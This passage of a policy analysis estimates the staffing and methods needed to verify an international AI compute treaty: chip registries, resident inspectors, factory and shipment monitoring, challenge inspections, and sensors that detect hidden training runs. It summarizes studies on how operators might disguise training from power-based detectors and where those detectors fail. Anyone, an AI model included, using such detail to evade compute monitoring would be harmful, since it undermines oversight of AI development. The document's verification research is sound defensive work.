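The rule that BIS issued in November 2026, which took effect immediately, addresses this gap. It requires data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and certain other countries to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to the five high-risk countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Officials checking compliance will therefore need to examine customer records as well as hardware, and a customer using a shell company is harder to detect than an empty rack.

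Congress is moving more slowly. The House has passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill, which would write controls on remote access into law. The Korea Times reported in November that senators were considering separate proposals on chip tracking, licence reviews and pressure on allies to match American restrictions. In early December, the Chip Security Act was still on hold pending passage of the annual defence bill.

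Until Congress pays for more staff, BIS would have to cut other checks to make room for any chip inspections. If it devoted a tenth of its 2021 total of checks to data centres, it could make 100 visits a year. If it chose the sites at random, it would have a 44% chance of catching two emptied sites in the reference fleet, the same as under a treaty cap of 100 visits.

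## What do sampled visits leave uncovered, and what staff would cover it?

Sampled visits are poor at catching violations that involve only a few chips, and they can't reveal chips missing from the registry or forbidden work on chips that are all in place. Closing these gaps with people alone takes hundreds of inspectors, because staffing a single post day and night takes five people. Sensors could replace most of those inspectors, but they would still require staff beyond the 10 inspectors who sample the reference fleet.

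### Violations of a few chips

Under some proposed rules, inspectors would have to notice the loss of two or three servers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025, would require any group of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025.

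The limit is this low because the treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval and monitoring. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. MIRI's researchers call their numbers best guesses and say the limit might later have to fall, for example to eight H100s.

Suppose a fleet has 10 million chips, and inspectors must have a 90% chance of noticing within six months that 16 are missing. The IAEA formula gives

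10,000,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/16)) ≈ 1.34 million checks

The table shows how quickly the work grows as the violation shrinks. It assumes ten minutes per check and leaves out travel.

| Violation size (M) | Checks per six-month window | Inspectors for the checks alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 2,300 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 chips | 23,000 | 4 |
| 100 chips | 228,000 | 43 |
| 16 chips | 1.34 million | 254 |
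| 7 chips | 2.8 million | 531 |
| Any number (full count) | 10 million | 1,900 |

The table includes a row for seven chips because the draft also caps memory at 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, and seven of Nvidia's newer B200 chips exceed that.

If only 16 chips were missing, inspectors would have to examine more than one chip in eight to detect the loss, and a sample would lose most of its advantage over a full count. But a full count would also turn up every clerical error. The draft has states update their registers every 90 days. If 5% of the chips fail each year and operators replace them at an even rate, the register would contain about 62,000 outdated entries on an average day, and the 16 missing chips would be among them.

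Controlling the movement of chips makes more sense. Under the MIRI draft, states must announce every planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the transfer. A broken chip stays on the register until an international body certifies its destruction. Inspectors at the exits then only have to notice two servers leaving without permission, so the number of inspectors needed depends on the number of exits and hardly at all on the size of the fleet.

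### The cost of constant presence

A resident post is a position at a site that someone fills around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and an inspector who works 220 days of eight hours covers 1,760 of them:

8,760 ÷ 1,760 ≈ 5 people per post

Two posts at each of 20 sites therefore need about 200 people. One post could be at the exit and the other among the servers. Rival states might prefer to staff one post each, so that neither had to rely on the other's inspectors. At the 200 sites of the reference fleet, the same coverage would take about 2,000 people.

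When the reference fleet's million chips are in 20 sites, sampled visits take only 1.5 inspectors, so constant presence needs more than 130 times the staff. Constant presence is worth considering only if inspectors have to catch tiny violations. For 10 million chips in 20 sites, the two methods need about the same number of people when inspectors have to catch a violation of about 20 chips. Even then, the methods cover different violations, since a guard at the exit won't notice a chip altered in its rack.

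Money may be less of an obstacle than the number of people needed. At the $300,000 per post that CNAS assumed for its own inspectors, a staff of 200 would cost $60 million a year, about 0.15% of the price of a million chips at $40,000 each.

States have accepted this kind of presence before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years, watching every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a plant in Utah. Stationing thirty inspectors at each of 20 data centres would take 600 people, three times the estimate above.

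Votkinsk was also easier to guard. The inspectors could weigh vehicles and X-ray some of them, but only those large enough to hold a relevant missile. Two servers fit in a car and loose chips fit in a bag, so a post at a data centre would have to search much smaller loads or rely on seals that show when someone has opened a server.

The US nuclear regulator uses a lighter arrangement, with two resident inspectors in each commercial power plant. At that rate, 20 sites would need only 40 inspectors, though two people working ordinary hours cover less than a quarter of the week. American slaughterhouses may not operate unless federal inspectors are present. A data centre can't stop computing every evening, but an agreement could require inspectors to be present whenever the racks or the loading dock are opened, with seals and cameras on both at other times. A site with 50,000 chips and a 5%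 annual failure rate replaces about 48 chips a week, which technicians could probably manage during the inspectors' working hours. For detecting missing hardware, this looks like a better option than 200 people on shifts.

### Chips that the registry does not list

Baker would look for undeclared chips outside the declared sites by checking chip factories and shipments and by making short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious places.

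Factory monitoring lets ordinary sampling detect chips that would otherwise go undeclared. If inspectors make sure that every chip's identifier is registered before the chip leaves the plant, a chip that its owner later hides will still have a registry entry, and sampling can reveal that the chip is missing.

Few plants would need inspectors. According to the MIRI draft, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors in AI chips, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most of them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that these chips need. Monitoring under the draft would also cover testing, packaging and server assembly.

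Suppose, for illustration, that this comes to ten plants with two resident posts each, one where workers count finished and rejected chips and one at the loading dock. Staffing them would take about 100 people, or 300 if each plant were staffed like Votkinsk.

The inspectors couldn't examine every chip. If the world's stock of about 28 million AI chips doubles every nine months, factories are making roughly 70,000 a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,450 people. The makers' test equipment would have to read the identifiers, while inspectors compared the totals and checked a sample. One person could do about 6,000 checks in little more than half a year. If 10,000 of a year's chips had false or missing entries, that many checks would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one. Almost all of the staff would be there to stop chips from leaving uncounted.

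Shipments need fewer inspectors present, provided the records are reliable. Suppose those chips travel in about 5,200 consignments of 5,000 each. If two consignments were stolen, a violation of 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to attend about 3,560 randomly chosen deliveries to have a 90% chance of catching at least one theft. At eight inspector-days per visit, that takes 129 inspectors. Matching each factory's dispatch records with signed arrival records, and visiting only where the two disagree, would take far fewer. If 1% of consignments arrived late or incomplete, two inspectors could follow up all 52. A false arrival record would pass this comparison, but later sampling at the declared site could still expose it.

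Sampled visits don't cover chips that left the factory before monitoring began. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects tracking new production to be considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they may not appear in any formal records. MIRI's researchers add that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If a first inventory missed just 1% of today's stock, 280,000 chips would remain outside the system, compared with the about 6,000 used to train PaLM.

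The first inventory would also need extra staff temporarily. The draft gives states 120 days to find their larger groups of chips, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. If two inspectors could confirm each site in a four-day visit, about 52 inspectors could finish in time. That assumes the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database and another 370 that it may be missing. If the missing sites were smaller and numbered 1,800, the work would take 210 inspectors.

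### A reserve for challenge inspections

Once the registry is in place, finding a secret site depends mainly on information from outside the inspectorate. MIRI's researchers think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from their size and power use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret buildings, partly because training could be distributed across sites.

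Nuclear inspectors also depend on others for leads. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies voluntarily give them tips, which they combine with their own limited information to investigate a suspect site. In every known case where the older safeguards missed an undeclared facility, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

Suppose a challenge team has ten people, each inspection takes them a week, and there is one inspection a month. That is 840 inspector-days a year, or about four full-time inspectors. But if ten people must be ready to leave on any day of the year, the reserve needs 3,650 inspector-days, or 17 people. Keeping a team in each of two regions would take 33 people. These figures are also illustrations. The staff needed depends much more on the number of regions than on the number of inspections.

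A larger reserve does little if tips are rare or states refuse entry. The chance of exposing a secret site is roughly

chance of a tip × chance of getting in × chance that the search succeeds

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 80% and 90% gives 36%. Making the search perfect, instead of 90%, would raise the result only to 40%. The draft treaty's protection and incentives for informants might do more than extra inspectors because they act on the weakest factor, the 50%.

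Inspectors' chance of getting into a site depends on who approves the inspection. In the draft, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China. Read alone, that article would let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The automatic triggers that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would avoid this, but only at sites where someone is already measuring computing activity.

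### Forbidden work on intact chips

A chip can be in the right rack, unaltered and on the registry, and still be training a forbidden model. Visits are badly suited to catching this because the training may finish quickly. At the speed MIRI assumes, the 5,000 H100s at a single site in the reference fleet would reach 10^22 operations in 34 minutes and pass 10^24 in a little over two days. An inspector who arrives the next week would find no evidence of the training unless the chips keep logs like those Shavit proposed.

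The draft would therefore require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility before any training run above 10^22 operations starts. The inspectors would first confirm that the run's code uses only approved methods. If each of the reference fleet's 200 sites started one such run a week, and two inspectors each spent half a day reviewing it, approvals would take 47 people, not counting travel.

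That still leaves runs that nobody declares. Three papers from 2026 test whether sensors can find them.

**Metering a whole site.** When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. The cycle repeats about once a second, so the site's electricity use rises and falls regularly. Running a finished model for users, known as inference, produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this difference to detect training with a meter that the operator doesn't control.

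The ripple is hard to follow because its frequency drifts as chips overheat or slow down. Their detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

score = (total strength along the path − total frequency jumps) ÷ number of frames

A real ripple scores well because it stays strong while its frequency changes slowly. Random fluctuations may be strong in one frame, but following them requires large jumps in frequency. In simulations of an operator who wasn't hiding anything, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large run. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

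Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways in which an operator might disguise a run. Only one hid a large share of recordings from the detector, and in its strongest form it concealed training in 73% of them. But a forbidden run usually lasts much longer than five minutes, so a test can combine evidence from many recordings. Each recording gets a value of 1/(2√P), where P is the share of harmless recordings that score at least as high. The test multiplies these values as they come in and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A recording with P = 0.01 has a value of 5, so five of those in a row would be enough. After a day, the test had caught 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate designed to stay below 0.1%.

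In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the strongest form of disguise also required 93% more computing to train the model equally well. If that held for large models, a violator would need almost twice as many chips or twice as much time, which would give other methods a better chance of detecting the violation. But a model this small is weak evidence of how much extra computing a frontier developer would need.

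All the detection rates come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers built their own model of inference and haven't compared it with a real site. The detector also responds to any load whose power use rises and falls as it does in training, and some ordinary inference may follow that pattern. If a site has permission for small training runs, inspectors can't tell from the meter whether a ripple comes from a permitted run or a forbidden one.

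In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs of 162 kinds of work on nine chip models and built software to recognise AI training. The software was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work as training.

They then spent five rounds trying to fool the software, retraining it on each attempt. In the hardest test, the evader knew how the previous version worked and used an evasion method that the new version hadn't been trained on. Detection was between 43% and 87%. Results were much better for training spread across several chips, which is the case that matters most, but the largest set-up had only eight chips. The detection method also relies on readings that the operator can't falsify, which would require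 secure hardware and firmware on every monitored chip.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power cable of one H200. He used recordings of the operator's declared work to teach the software what was permitted, and had it flag everything else rather than look for training specifically. In the continuous test, the software detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

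This method depends on the quality of the first recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would easily notice that failure, but if some training got into the recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm on declared work. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and then test the monitor with several kinds of forbidden work.

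| Study | Evidence | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated sites | At least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes; 87% of the best-disguised runs in a day | 1% per five-minute recording; about 0.1% per day-long test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Up to eight real chips at a time | 98.9% overall; 43–87% in the hardest test | 3.06% |
| Kimpson | One real chip | 188 of 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |

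Kimpson's result is the most impressive of the three and also the narrowest. Nobody has published a test of any of these methods on a working data centre whose operator was trying to defeat the method.

### Do sensors reduce the staff?

Sensors require far fewer staff than resident posts, but they don't reduce the staff needed for sampled visits, because the two methods detect different violations. A power meter won't show that 50 of a site's 5,000 chips are missing, so inspectors still have to sample serial numbers, which don't show what the chips are computing.

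Suppose inspectors put a sealed power meter at each of the reference fleet's 200 sites. Installing the meters might take two inspectors a week per site, or about 13 person-years in all. The next table shows the estimated staff needed after installation.

| Task | Assumption | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling declared chips | 274 visits a year | 10 |
| Servicing meters and checking seals | An extra day for a pair at every site once a year, and 20 extra visits | 2.5 |
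| Following up alarms | A new test at each site every day, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 2.7 |
| Watching the incoming data | One post, day and night | 5 |

The total is about 20 people, twice as many as for sampling alone but a hundredth of the 2,000 needed to fill two resident posts at every site. Servicing takes few extra staff because the sampled visits already reach about 180 of the 200 sites in a year.

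The estimate is sensitive to the number of alarms. At the simulated rate, there would be 73 false alarms a year across all the sites. If inspectors reacted to every five-minute recording that crossed the 1% threshold, there would be about 210,000. If a harmless job at each site set off the meter once a week, visiting every time would take 378 inspectors. An inspectorate would have to settle most alarms remotely, perhaps by asking the operator for records of the work and rerunning part of it. It would also need someone to maintain a list of each site's harmless patterns.

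Sensors on individual chips make this worse. If inspectors fitted probes like Kimpson's to a random sample of 230 chips, one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 630 alarms a day, and reviewing each for ten minutes would take 22 people. That rate comes from a single alarm, so the true one could easily be several times higher or far lower. The first recordings also take staff. If operators changed their declared work four times a year, and each change needed a four-day visit by two inspectors, the 200 sites would require another 29 inspectors.

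Optimists can reply that these are early prototypes and that better software could remove most of the false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the defender has the advantage, because training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Kimpson and colleagues argue that even a modest meter makes hidden training detectable and expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues' plan for continuous monitoring needs this kind of evidence.

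There may also be simpler ways to limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time, fast connections with each other but very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions but would be of little use for a large training run across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables for tampering during ordinary visits, which would cover part of the problem of misuse. Scher and Thiergart also say that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An agreement signed soon would therefore need more inspectors than one signed after the sensors had matured.

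Sceptics doubt that the monitoring would ever cover enough chips, or that rivals would believe it. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let anyone track AI chips in military data centres. A government might also stockpile chips before an agreement takes effect. Even if nobody had tampered with the monitors, the suspicion that someone could do so might undermine trust. MIRI's researchers partly agree. They think current remote monitoring technology probably has weaknesses that owners could exploit, so they would require continuous on-site monitoring until something better exists.

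The sceptics seem right about the next few years. None of the three detection methods has had a realistic trial, and rivals could hardly base an agreement on a false-alarm rate from a simulation. But the objection about military sites also applies to human inspectors, who can't enter those buildings, so it argues against trusting any inspectorate too far and is only a weak reason to prefer people to meters at sites open to both.

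If states trust neither, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. This would be the easiest condition to verify, because two inspectors could seal the power supply and return occasionally, and any reading above zero would be a reason to investigate. The owner would bear the cost. At a site with 5,000 chips worth $40,000 each, $200 million of hardware would sit idle.
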